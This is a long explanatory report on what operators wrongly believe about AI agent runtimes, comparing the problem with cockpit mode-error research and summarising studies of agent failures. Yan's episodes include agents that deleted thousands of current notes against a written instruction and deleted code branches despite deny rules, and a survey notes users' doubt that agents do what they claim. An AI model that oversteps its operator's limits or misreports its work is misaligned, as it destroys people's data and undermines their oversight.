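# What operators wrongly believe about AI agent runtimes: scheduling, memory, resumption and concurrency

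## What is an agent runtime, and what does an operator have to believe about it?

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as programs that read files, run commands or send email. The model only produces text. A second program, the runtime, calls the model, carries out the actions described in that text and keeps a record of the work. The operator is the person who gives the agent its task and supervises it, and need not be a software developer. An effect is any change the agent makes outside the model, such as renaming a folder or making a payment.

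The vocabulary is unsettled, and many engineers call the same program a "harness" or "scaffolding". Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, noted that people also use "harness" for whole products and for test suites, and proposed four conditions for an agent harness: a loop that alternates between the model and its actions, an interface to tools, management of what the model reads, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. Restate's *What is an Agent Runtime?*, a page from a company that sells such software, divides the program into a harness, which runs the loop, and a runtime underneath, which lets work survive crashes and long waits. Restate concedes that the boundaries are not standardized. An operator rarely has reason to care which layer does what, since a promise about resuming or deleting can fail in either, and "runtime" in its broad sense covers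 both.

### The agent loop

Suppose an operator sets an agent to tidy a mailbox of 40,000 messages overnight, starting at 2 a.m. The operator tells it to file the newsletters, archive the receipts, and ask before deleting anything.

The coding agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub all run on the same basic cycle, and an inbox agent can use it too. Bolin (2026) describes it for OpenAI's Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The runtime assembles a prompt from the product's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the operator's task, then sends it to the model. The model's reply is either a final message or a request for a tool call. For an inbox agent, that call might be a search for every message with an unsubscribe link. The runtime runs the search, appends the results to the prompt and calls the model again. If the next reply is a request to move 300 of those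 messages to a folder, the runtime moves them, appends the mail server's confirmation and calls the model a third time. The cycle ends when a reply contains no tool call.

In GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, each pass through the loop is exactly one model call, and each call includes the full conversation so far, according to GitHub's *The agent loop*. Codex also sends the whole conversation every time. The model retains nothing between calls, so its apparent memory of the task is text that the runtime has sent again.

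The loop can end in several ways besides a final message. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of Anthropic's coding agent, lists four: a cap on the number of turns, a prompt too long for the model, a halt from a hook (a script the operator has attached to a point in the loop), and an explicit abort. Neither turns nor spending is capped by default (Anthropic, *How the agent loop works*).

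Even the word "turn" has two meanings. In that guide, written for developers, a turn is one round of model output and tool execution. In its worked example, the agent runs some tests, reads two files, then edits one and tests again. A cap of two turns would stop it before the edit. In Anthropic's Claude Code glossary, a turn lasts from the operator's message to the end of the agent's response, however many tool calls that takes. An operator who sets a limit of 50 turns with the glossary's meaning in mind sets a far tighter limit than intended.

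### Which decisions belong to the model, and which to the runtime

The model picks the next action, and the runtime determines whether and in what form it happens. In Claude Code, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the model has no direct access to files, the command line or the network. It emits a structured request, and the runtime parses it, checks permissions, runs the tool and collects the result. *EvoX* (2026), a paper on another runtime, concludes that what an agent does depends on both the model's proposal and how the runtime processes it. One model call may lead to several actions or to none.

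Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, divide the runtime's work into six jobs. The last column applies them to the inbox.

| Job | What the runtime does | In the inbox task |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Converts raw tool output into something the model can use | Cuts a server listing down to sender, date and subject |
| Context | Selects the instructions, history and tool descriptions for the next call | Includes, or leaves out, the sentence about asking first |
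| Control | Handles retries, delegation, requests for human input and stopping | Tries again when the mail server times out |
| Act | Maps the model's request onto a real operation | Turns "archive these" into a mail-server command |
| Update | Stores memory and files | Records which folders are finished |
| Govern | Enforces permissions, budgets and checks | Holds a deletion until the operator answers |

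The rule about asking before deleting can go in the "context" row or the "govern" row. If the operator types it into the task, it is a written instruction, which the model reads but may not follow. If the operator enters it in the settings as a permission rule, it is an enforced rule, and code compares each request with a list before anything runs. Claude Code checks its "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first one that matches. When a rule blocks a request, the model receives a rejection in place of the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

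Liu and colleagues argue that a manipulated model cannot override rules of this kind, because separate code enforces them. Their argument applies only to actions that the code controls. Codex, for example, has a sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses a command can access, but Bolin points out that it covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the operator connects from elsewhere, such as a mail connector, need their own guardrails.

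### One night, and the beliefs it rests on

An operator who schedules a run for 2 a.m. has to believe that it will start then. That depends not on the model but on a scheduler, a program that starts other programs at set times. Red Hat's *Cron Jobs*, an older guide to the scheduler in Kubernetes (a system for running programs across many servers), warns that a job starts "approximately once" per scheduled time, meaning that in some circumstances it does not start and in others it starts twice. An administrator can also set a deadline for late starts, and Kubernetes' *Cron jobs* explains that the scheduler skips any run that misses the deadline and waits for the next scheduled time. If the agent runs on a laptop, the laptop also has to be awake. Anthropic's glossary distinguishes local sessions from cloud sessions, which keep running after the laptop is closed.

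By 4 a.m. the agent has gone through thousands of subject lines, and the sleeping operator is relying on a second belief, that the agent still has the operator's rule. Whether it does depends on the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call, including both input and output. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every listing of messages takes up some of the window, and a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Near the limit, the runtime usually replaces the older part of the conversation with a short summary, a process called compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in this process, and advises operators to put lasting rules in a file that the runtime reloads.

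The original words still exist in the stored session, which is the runtime's log of messages, tool calls and results. The runtime can use this log to reopen the conversation later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* has a section headed "The session is not Claude's context window". An operator can scroll up and find their own rule in the log even though the model no longer receives it.

Suppose the operator wakes at five, sees the agent archiving personal letters, and types "stop". The third belief is that this message reaches the agent. But the message waits in a queue until the runtime puts it into a prompt, and only then does the model receive it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* distinguishes two ways to intervene in Claude Code. Pressing Escape cancels the running tool call, and the agent waits. If the operator instead types "stop" and presses Enter, which engineers call steering,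 the agent keeps working, and the model reads "stop" as text to interpret once the current tool calls have finished.

Later the agent requests permission to delete 1,200 old newsletters. The runtime pauses for approval and saves a checkpoint, a stored record of the run's state from which it can continue. The operator approves, believing that the deletion will run only once. The machine may have restarted in the meantime. LangChain's *Durable execution*, part of the manual for the agent-building toolkit LangGraph, states that a resumed workflow replays from a defined starting point, such as the beginning of the step where it stopped, rather than continuing from the same line of code. Whether the replay repeats an effect depends on where the developer drew the boundaries between steps and on which of two guarantees the system gives.

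An exactly-once guarantee means that an effect happens only once, so a $20 refund reaches the customer once even if something crashes on the way. An at-least-once guarantee means that the effect happens but may be repeated. For example, a runtime might send an email, crash before recording that it did, and send the same email again after the restart. Message queues between programs often provide only at-least-once delivery. The Agent Stack's *Runtimes, Workflows, and Durable Execution* gives the example of Amazon's SQS, whose standard queues may deliver a message more than once.

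Repeating an action does no harm if the action is idempotent, which Jena, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines as a property of operations that can be applied many times without changing the result beyond the first application. In the inbox example, replaying an approved step that moves 1,200 specific messages to the trash changes nothing, because they are already there, but replaying one that deletes "the 1,200 oldest" removes another 1,200. LangChain therefore advises developers to make operations idempotent where they can, or to use an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving system detect a repeated request.

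The operator then notices that a folder of invoices was deleted along with the newsletters, and turns to the last belief, that the deletion can be undone. "Checkpoint" has a second meaning in Claude Code, where it is a restore point to which the operator can rewind the files, the conversation or both. Its file snapshots do not cover remote systems such as databases, and a mailbox on a provider's server is a remote system. Rewinding would restore the conversation as it stood before the deletion, but the invoices would still be missing. Recovering them depends on whether the mail provider keeps a trash folder.

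Operators also assume, though few would say so, that nothing else is changing the mailbox while the agent works. Anthropic's runtime can run read-only tools in parallel and runs tools that change something one after another, but this ordering applies only to a single agent's tool calls. A second agent, a mail filter or the operator's own phone can still change the mailbox between those calls or during them.

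### Three ways a belief can fail

The beliefs the operator held when going to bed are part of what psychologists call a mental model, a person's internal representation of a system. People build a mental model by using the system, and their prior knowledge and expectations shape it. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) give an example of a wrong one in the workshop proposal *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*. Programmers list files in a .gitignore file so that their version-control software will skip them. A programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read those files may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

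People use such models to decide when they can stop watching an agent. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) uses the term "perceived control contract" for the boundary a person relies on when letting an agent proceed without asking again. Yan observes that people base this boundary on signals of very unequal strength: a rule in code, a sentence in a prompt, a label on a screen, or what the agent did last time. A belief based on these signals can fail in three ways.

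The operator may misunderstand a documented rule. For example, an operator may expect a rewind to restore deleted mail, though Anthropic states that file checkpoints do not cover remote systems. Operators may also assume that code enforces a request they have only typed. Better teaching or plainer documentation could in principle correct these beliefs.

In other cases the operator cannot see which rule is in force. Someone may know that compaction can drop an early instruction and still be unable to tell whether last night's summary kept the one about deleting. Rereading the manual does not help, because the answer depends on the state of that run. Defaults can also change without the operator noticing. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, terminal sessions start in a mode where a second model reviews most actions instead of asking the operator; in earlier versions, that was the starting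 mode only on certain subscription plans. An operator who has not checked the mode may wait for a question that never comes. Human-factors researchers use the term "mode error" for acting in a way that would be correct in a different mode from the one the machine is in.

Sometimes the operator is right and the software doesn't behave as promised. Suppose the operator enters "ask before deleting" as a permission rule and the settings page lists it as active, but a defect lets a deletion through unchecked. More care in forming the belief would not have prevented this. Yan sorts such gaps into four kinds and counts only this one as a defect in the narrow sense.

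Some cases fit more than one category. Yan has a separate category for capabilities the person did not know the agent had. If the inbox agent can also empty the trash folder, and a sentence deep in the connector's manual mentions it, readers will disagree over whether to blame the operator for not knowing or the screen for not showing it. To classify an incident confidently, an investigator needs to know what the documentation promised at the time, what the operator could see, and what the code did.

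## What did research on cockpits learn about people who lose track of an automatic system?

Airline pilots have supervised software that acts on its own for long stretches since the 1980s. Reports of mode errors on modern flight decks began late in that decade, according to Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks* (2008). She reviews twenty years of research and names poor feedback, inadequate mental models and system complexity as the main contributors to these errors.

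Much of this work concerns the flight management system, a computer that can fly an airliner from takeoff through landing. The pilots type in a route with target altitudes and speeds, or dial a single target into a panel. They also select a mode, which determines how the system flies the aircraft toward the target. A screen in front of each pilot shows the active modes as short labels. The pilots then watch and step in when something has to change, which is roughly what an agent's operator does.

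### What the pilots did not know

Sarter and Woods (1993) collected their studies of pilots on the Boeing 737-300 in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Those who replied had flown about 7,700 hours on average, including more than 900 on this aircraft, but 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Among pilots new to computerized cockpits, 54% agreed with the second statement, compared with 11% of the 19 who had flown one before. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are a weak guide to pilots in general.

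In one incident the pilots described, a controller told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They complied but did not correct the cruising altitude stored in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where the display showed the descent beginning, it stayed level, although the autopilot and the descent mode were both on. Its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the crew worked out why. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. A further 54 concerned data that the computer rejected because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, each of which needed a different format for the same entry.

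A questionnaire can only reveal the gaps that pilots know about. To find the others, Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots, one at a time, fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor sat in the other seat, while an observer introduced failures and asked questions during quiet stretches. Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern.

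Pilots did much worse in rare situations. Just before takeoff, each pilot had to explain how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle, the automatic control of engine thrust, switched on. Below 64 knots the autothrottle drives the engines toward takeoff power, so if the pilot only pulls the thrust levers back, they advance again. The pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle as well. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. Of the four who included it, one was following standard procedure and did not know what the step was for. Another 15% of the pilots had what psychologists call inert knowledge, meaning they could describe in the debriefing exactly what the autothrottle does during takeoff but had not applied this when asked how to abandon one.

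Later in the flight the observer cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The only sign of the failure on the main display was that some symbols disappeared. Pilots look at that display during the final descent, yet some took several minutes to notice.

Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots at least once entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would act on it, and were then surprised that the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods suggest that these pilots were communicating with the system as they would with a human colleague, who would only need to be told the target.

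The researchers found more problems, and worse ones, than the survey had led them to expect, particularly among the experienced pilots. One comment in the debriefing was, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots could rely on a few familiar methods for years and seldom met a situation that would have exposed what they didn't know. The comparison between the survey and the simulator flight is loose, because they involved different people and different tasks, but it is still a reason to distrust any count of mistaken beliefs based on self-reports.

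### Modes that change by themselves

Early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user did something. A person had to act to make a mode error, for instance by typing a sentence while the program was waiting for commands. A flight management system also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a target, or when the computer detects that a pilot's instruction is making the flight unsafe. For example, if a pilot orders a climb at a fixed number of feet per minute and the aircraft loses too much speed, the system switches to a mode that protects the speed and lets the rate of climb change. When Sarter and Woods asked what happens in an overly steep climb, none of the six trainees answered correctly, and five of the 14 experienced pilots got it wrong.

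A pilot can make a mode error by doing nothing when the automation changes its behavior. Sarter and Woods therefore widened the concept to include failures to intervene. Pilots do not watch the mode labels for the whole flight, so to avoid this kind of error they have to know roughly when a change is due and check the labels then.

The researchers give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by pointing its nose down. One of the three ways to enter this mode was indirect. The aircraft switched to it if the pilot chose a lower altitude while within 200 feet of the altitude chosen before. They think the pilot did not realize the aircraft was that close, so he neither expected a mode change nor checked for one. The crew discovered the change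 ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover. Of the 146 people on board, 92 died, according to the *Airbus A320-231* page of the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) traces mode problems to three factors: people misidentify the current mode, don't understand how the system behaves in it, or can't predict what the next mode change will do. The Bangalore pilot failed to predict a change. Most of the pilots who got the abandoned takeoff wrong did not know what the autothrottle was doing at that speed. The paper defines a mode as a system's manner of behavior and notes that a complex system has many at once because each component has its own, so a pilot who asks what mode the system is in needs a list of modes.

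### The same action with two outcomes

Even an operator who fully understands an automatic system can lose track of it when the display omits the fact that matters. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives an example from Degani's own driving. On a highway on a rainy night, he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour, the speed of the traffic. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By his exit he had forgotten about the cruise control. The exit ramp ran downhill, then uphill into a curve at a busy intersection. He took his foot off the pedal to slow down, but just below 40 the cruise control cut in, and he lost control of the car as it sped into the intersection, which happened to be empty.

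Andre and Degani's analysis divides the system into five states. The last column gives the result of the action Degani took.

| Cruise control | Who controls the speed | If the driver lifts off the gas pedal at 60 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver | The car keeps slowing |
| On, no speed set | Driver | The car keeps slowing |
| On, 40 mph stored, driver has braked | Driver | The car keeps slowing |
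| On, 40 mph set, driver overriding with the gas pedal | Driver | The car slows to 40, then the machine holds it there |
| On, 40 mph set and active | Machine | Does not arise: the foot is already off and the car is doing 40 |

In the second and fourth rows the switches are in the same position, and this car had no light to show that the cruise control was engaged, so the dashboard looks the same in both cases. The driver performs the same action but gets a different result. Andre and Degani point out that even a driver who understood the system completely and accurately could tell the cases apart only by remembering the earlier button press, and they argue that a display should make such memory unnecessary. The operator of an agent has the same problem after compaction, because they cannot see whether a rule survived it.

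### Finding the surprises before anyone flies

Degani discovered the flaw in the cruise control while driving. Engineers can look for such flaws in advance with model checking, in which a program works through every sequence of events that a simplified description of a system allows. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) explains the method through an incident that NASA researchers had seen in an MD-88 airliner simulator.

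The captain had permission to climb to 5,000 feet and entered that altitude. This armed altitude capture, a setting that makes the aircraft stop climbing when it gets there. As the aircraft came close, the autopilot entered a separate mode for leveling off smoothly, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which took the autopilot out of the leveling mode. Nothing was now armed to stop the climb, so the aircraft went past 5,000 feet. The only sign of danger had been a small window on the display going blank. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, but it had armed and then disarmed. The aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet.

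Rushby wrote two descriptions of this system. The first describes the autopilot with two variables: its current climbing or holding mode, and whether capture is armed. The second describes what a pilot might reasonably believe, with a single variable: once switched on, capture stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot switches it off. Both change in response to the same six events, four of them button presses by the pilot and two of them the aircraft approaching and reaching the altitude. He then stated the condition under which belief and machine agree:

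*pilot believes capture is on* ⇔ (*capture is armed* or *autopilot is leveling off*)

The program tries the events in every possible order and stops as soon as the two sides differ. On a 1990s desktop computer, it took 0.24 seconds to print a counterexample in which the pilot arms capture, the aircraft approaches the altitude, and the pilot then selects a rate of climb. The pilot now wrongly believes the aircraft will level off.

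Rushby then tried a repair that Leveson and Palmer had proposed after studying the same incident by hand. It keeps capture armed until the aircraft is holding the altitude. The program found a surprise that their study had not reported. Pressing the altitude-hold button now disarmed capture without the pilot expecting it. Rushby corrected that, and the program found another surprise. After one more change, the program searched all seven states that the system could reach and found no disagreement.

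He also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that randomly flips the pilot's belief, and he added a light that shows whether capture is armed. He proved that no action then has a surprising result, assuming the pilot checks the light before every action.

Rushby describes other limits of the method. Analysts can't observe a pilot's mental model directly, so they have to construct a plausible one, for instance from training material. The analysis does not cover attention or whether pilots recall the right model at the right time. His description of the autopilot was only an illustration, and he did not know how closely it matched the real aircraft. But other teams have applied the approach to more realistic designs. A group from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins analyzed part of a simplified model of a regional jet's guidance system. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*,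 reports that they found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, and missing feedback about the current mode. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, examined a system for car drivers and found 52 transitions in which the interface was ambiguous about the system's internal state.

### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco in good weather struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, and 49 passengers and crew suffered serious injuries. The official account is *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

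The aircraft was too high as it neared the runway, so the pilot flying, a captain in training on the 777, selected a mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. In this mode the aircraft climbs or descends to the altitude set on the control panel. According to one of the investigators in Rosenkrans (2015), *Lasting Impact*, the pilot had set that altitude to 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier, in case they had to abandon the landing, and had apparently forgotten it. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.

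None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change, although the display showed it for ten seconds. The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would go back to controlling the speed, and that it would engage by itself if the aircraft became dangerously slow. The 777 does have such a feature, but it does not work in HOLD. At 500 feet the speed had dropped to 137 knots, the correct speed for the approach, and it kept dropping. The second captain took about 17 seconds to notice that it was too low, and the pilot flying took at least 24. The crew tried to abandon the landing 11 seconds before impact. According to Moore's report for the pilots' association AOPA, investigators said that starting nine seconds sooner could have prevented the crash.

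The crew could have restored automatic speed control without knowing it. Each captain had a switch for the flight director, which displays steering guidance. If both switches had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have changed mode again and held 137 knots. An informal company practice was to turn both off and then one back on. The crew followed it only loosely, and the two switches were never off together.

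Besides the mode error, the NTSB's probable cause includes the badly managed descent, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and the late attempt to abandon the landing. The contributing factors include fatigue and the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The false belief also helps to explain the poor monitoring. An investigator told Rosenkrans that the crew's confidence in the autothrottle affected where they looked. They paid less attention to the airspeed reading, which would have shown them their mistake.

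### What the remedies achieved

Aircraft makers design displays to draw attention to mode changes, but pilots still miss many of them. On Boeing's displays, a green box appears briefly around a label that has changed. Boeing's research, quoted in Rosenkrans's 2008 article, found that pilots miss 30 to 40% of these changes. Rosenkrans also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Each change appeared normally on the display, but 11 of the 12 pilots still strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

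US regulators responded in 2006 by amending their rule on flight guidance systems for the first time since 1964. The accompanying guidance calls for an extra attention-getting feature, such as a box that flashes for about ten seconds, when a waiting mode becomes active. For some situations, it also recommends a sound before the autopilot reaches its limits and disconnects. Sarter and Woods had argued in 1993 for signals that pilots can hear or feel, because pilots' eyes are busy when modes change most.

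Another option is to have the software block or question an action that looks like a mistake. Sarter and Woods were doubtful because the software would need information about what the pilot intended. Without it, the software would have to question almost every action, often at the worst moment.

Training and experience help with some tasks. In the simulator study, five of the six trainees could not describe how to program a temporary descent to avoid traffic, while all 14 experienced pilots could. But experience made a major difference on only three tasks, and the abandoned takeoff was not one of them. Pilots also learn much of what they know after formal training. In a 2012 study cited by Rosenkrans, 60% of pilots said they did not feel comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown with it in service for about three months. They estimated that 42% of what they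 knew about it came from that experience. Classroom warnings can fail. An Asiana ground instructor told investigators that the pilot of Flight 214 was among the students warned that the autothrottle's wake-up feature had exceptions. After the accident, more than twenty years after the first studies, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA to convene experts to find out which methods of teaching automation work best.

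Designers can also remove modes. In 2004, Boeing researchers counted about 25 modes for thrust, direction and altitude in a typical airliner. Boeing later presented a design with seven, which uses the same few modes in every phase of flight and labels them by what the aircraft will do, such as "climb" or "left turn". Rosenkrans gives no figures for pilot errors with this design. Fewer modes should mean less to learn, but people can still be surprised by a system with few modes, as the driver was by the cruise control with only five states.

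These figures show fairly well that a brief visual signal is not enough by itself. They are much weaker evidence about what would be enough, because none of them compares pilots with and without a given remedy under otherwise equal conditions.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

Pilots train for months and take regular tests. Manufacturers fix an aircraft's modes in advance, and regulators certify them. An agent's operator may have read no documentation, and the software can change from week to week. These differences suggest that operators of agents will be wrong at least as often as pilots, but they also mean that the percentages for pilots don't apply to agents. The 80% who mishandled the abandoned takeoff were answering one question about one autothrottle. Estimates for agents have to come from people using agents, as in Yan's 30 episodes.

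The flaw in the cruise control should carry over most directly to agent runtimes, because it does not depend on who is using the system. If two states of a cruise control or a runtime look the same on the screen but the same action has different results in them, neither a trained pilot nor a first-time user can tell from the screen what the action will do. Ordinary drivers also resemble agent operators more than pilots do, since nobody trains or tests them on the cruise control.

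Operators of AI agents probably also miss changes they did not ask for. The pilots who missed mode changes were sitting in front of the display, and watching it was part of their job, whereas an operator who has left an agent to work overnight is not looking at all. Some pilots took several minutes to notice missing symbols, which suggests that operators may be slow to notice a lost rule or a stopped schedule if the interface shows nothing when it happens. However, much of the pilots' trouble came in the busiest minutes of a flight, when they had seconds to react. An operator can often stop and read the log, though this may not help if the agent has already done something irreversible.

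Software changes caused trouble even in aviation, where three versions in one fleet produced 54 of the reported problems. Agent products change faster than cockpit software, so an operator's experience with last month's version can cause errors. This weakens the case for training, since pilots needed about three months in service to feel comfortable with systems that stayed mostly the same.

Operators who type "ask before deleting" and assume that the software will enforce it closely resemble the pilots who entered a target and forgot to activate a mode. An agent may make this mistake more likely, because it replies in ordinary language and can say that it has understood. This is a guess by analogy from cockpit evidence of seven pilots and 11 omissions, and flight computers don't reply in ordinary language.

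Model checking applies only partly to agent runtimes. Permission settings, message queues and checkpoints are ordinary code with states that an engineer can list, so a program could compare them with an operator's likely beliefs, much as Rushby did for the autopilot. A model checker could establish that a runtime always passes the operator's rule to the language model, or that it always blocks a deletion until someone approves. It could not establish that the language model will follow the rule, because the model's response can vary with everything else in the context window and can't be captured in a list of modes.

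## How often are operators wrong about agents?

No study has measured how often operators hold false beliefs about agent runtimes in general. The closest is a laboratory experiment from November 2026, which covers only beliefs about what a coding agent has stored in its memory. Other researchers have collected failures, bug reports and complaints, sometimes thousands of them. These collections show what kinds of mistakes operators make, but they leave out most operators who were wrong and never found out, and nearly all who were right.

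### Beliefs about memory, scored against the log

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 132 people who had used AI coding assistants. Each person used an agent to build parts of two web applications over four sessions. The runtime kept short notes between sessions, such as "commit messages should be concise", and put them back into the model's prompt. Each note's scope was one session, one project or everything the person did.

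The researchers compared three ways of handling the notes. In one group, the agent updated the notes itself, and participants could read only a summary. A second group could open and edit a plain text file they shared with the agent. The third group used MemoSync, the researchers' own design, which lists the notes one by one, proposes changes for approval and reports which notes the agent used.

After each session, participants saw every note in the store. For each note, they rated from 1 to 5 how completely they believed the agent remembered it and named the scope they thought it had. The researchers compared these answers with the system log. On average, participants with automatic memory got the scope wrong for about 30% of the notes, compared with about 24% for those with MemoSync. The text-file group did significantly worse than the MemoSync group. A developer who gets the scope wrong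 may expect a rule to stay in one project when the agent will also apply it in the next.

Completeness ratings, converted to percentages, averaged 94% for MemoSync, 87% for automatic memory and 76% for the text file. The runtime had stored every listed note in full, so the right answer was always 5, and the only possible mistake was to doubt a memory that the agent had. The experiment could not detect the opposite mistake, believing that the agent still has a rule it has lost, which would hurt the operator with the overnight inbox.

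The text-file group did worst, even though its members could open the file whenever they liked. They checked the memory about nine times over the four sessions, compared with 70 times in the MemoSync group. The groups differed in other ways, so the extra checking may not explain the whole gap. But the text-file group's infrequent checking is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' earlier interviews with 12 developers, who rarely read their instruction files in full once the files had grown long.

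### What operators say they understand

Operators' survey answers suggest they are wrong much less often. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood their agent's behavior, 24% said they partly did, and fewer than 1% said they did not. The survey did not test their understanding. In the interviews, where people had to explain their answers at length, almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. One said they understood only the output and "observable things". Another had approved an action expecting one result, but the agent did something else.

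The same survey found that 63% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. People can have these doubts and still feel they fully understand agents, since they can know the rules but distrust the reports. The doubts would also make sense if many of the 73% were rating their understanding of the agent's output, which they can see, rather than the runtime, which they mostly can't. There is no reason to think developers are better than Sarter and Woods's pilots at reporting what they don't know.

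Approval rates are also weak evidence that operators understand their agents. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, but users can approve requests they don't understand. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants took a quiz on a privacy policy's terms before deciding whether to accept them. Where the quiz result did not restrict their choice, 96.9% of those who passed accepted, as did 97.3% of those who failed. The experiment did not test agent permissions, but it shows that approval rates can be high even among people who don't understand the terms. In the survey, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

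### Thirty failures in three coding agents

Yan's study, the source of the term "perceived control contract", examines what operators were relying on when something went wrong. It uses GitHub issues, which are public reports about software, for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Yan's first search returned 137 reports, of which Yan chose 16 to read and kept 13. A broader search returned 1,161, including those 16. A script ranked them by whether they mentioned a consequential action, an expectation of control, and an attempt to intervene or recover. Yan read the 90 highest-ranked reports that were new and kept 15.

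In total, there were 106 screening decisions and 28 reports. The reports contain 30 episodes because three people described their experiences in one thread. Fourteen episodes come from Claude Code, 12 from Codex and four from Gemini CLI. To qualify, a report had to show what the person was trying to do, what limit they expected, and an agent action or change of state with real consequences. It also had to show either that the agent had apparently crossed the limit or that an attempt to stop or recover had failed.

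Yan sorted the episodes by the gap between what the operator relied on and what the software enforced.

| Gap | Episodes | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear enforcement | 17 | The control worked as built, but the operator could not see what it covered or which part of the agent applied it | A mode for screen sharing turned off the operator's permission settings |
| Unseen capability | 5 | The operator did not know the agent or tool could do something | The runtime gave the model the operator's sign-in email address, which ended up in ten saved code changes |
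| Written instruction treated as enforced | 5 | The operator relied on text that the model was free to misread or ignore | An agent told to show a list before deleting old notes deleted thousands of current ones |
| Broken control | 3 | The operator understood the control correctly, and it failed | Deny rules shown as active did not block a deletion |

Most of the operators had a reason for what they expected. In 12 episodes they relied on documented behavior or on what the interface showed, in five on a control they had configured, in five on an instruction they had written, and in one on the agent's past behavior. The other seven reports give no basis for the expectation. The operators seldom said which of these things they thought the software would enforce.

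The permission cases show how operators come to hold such a belief. One developer tried to stop Gemini CLI from deleting branches, which are separate lines of work in a code repository. They wrote rules against this and other dangerous commands. The tool listed 14 deny rules as loaded and active, and it is hard to see what else the developer could have checked. The agent still deleted a branch twice, and the branch survived only because there was a remote copy. A contributor to the project reproduced the fault and found that the runtime loaded the rules but did not apply them to shell commands, the typed instructions that agents use for much of their work.

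Another control failed in Codex's command-line tool. Programs inherit named values called environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. An operator configured a filter to keep certain variables from the agent, but the agent's shell still displayed all the variables it was meant to hide. A controlled comparison traced the fault to a feature that saved a snapshot of the shell, which restored variables after the filter removed them. The filter worked when the feature was off. The third broken control was a schedule that kept running past its limit. The evidence for that failure is the operator's own count from their logs.

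In the screen-sharing case, a "demo mode" disabled the operator's hooks and project permissions for three days without notice, while the tool's diagnostic reported no problem. Yan classifies this as unclear enforcement because the mode worked as designed. Another reader might call it a broken control because the operator's settings were in place but had no effect.

Operators can also believe an agent has more freedom than it does. Some users of Codex's desktop app chose full access and set approvals to "never ask", then authorized the deletion of specific files and cache folders. The app blocked the deletions with only the explanation "blocked by policy". The users could not approve them individually because they had turned off approval prompts. One user reverse-engineered the app and found that a saved mode, hidden from the settings screen, was overriding the one displayed there. Nothing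 was lost, but these users were as wrong about which rule applied as the person whose permissions had vanished.

The study also records when people noticed the problem. Nobody noticed before the action began, which is unsurprising because the study included only reports of actions with real consequences, and an operator who spots a problem in advance will usually prevent the action. Of the 30 people, nine noticed during the action and five after it but before it had further effects. The other 16, just over half, found out only from the damage, even though the people in the study were mostly experienced developers with access to logs.

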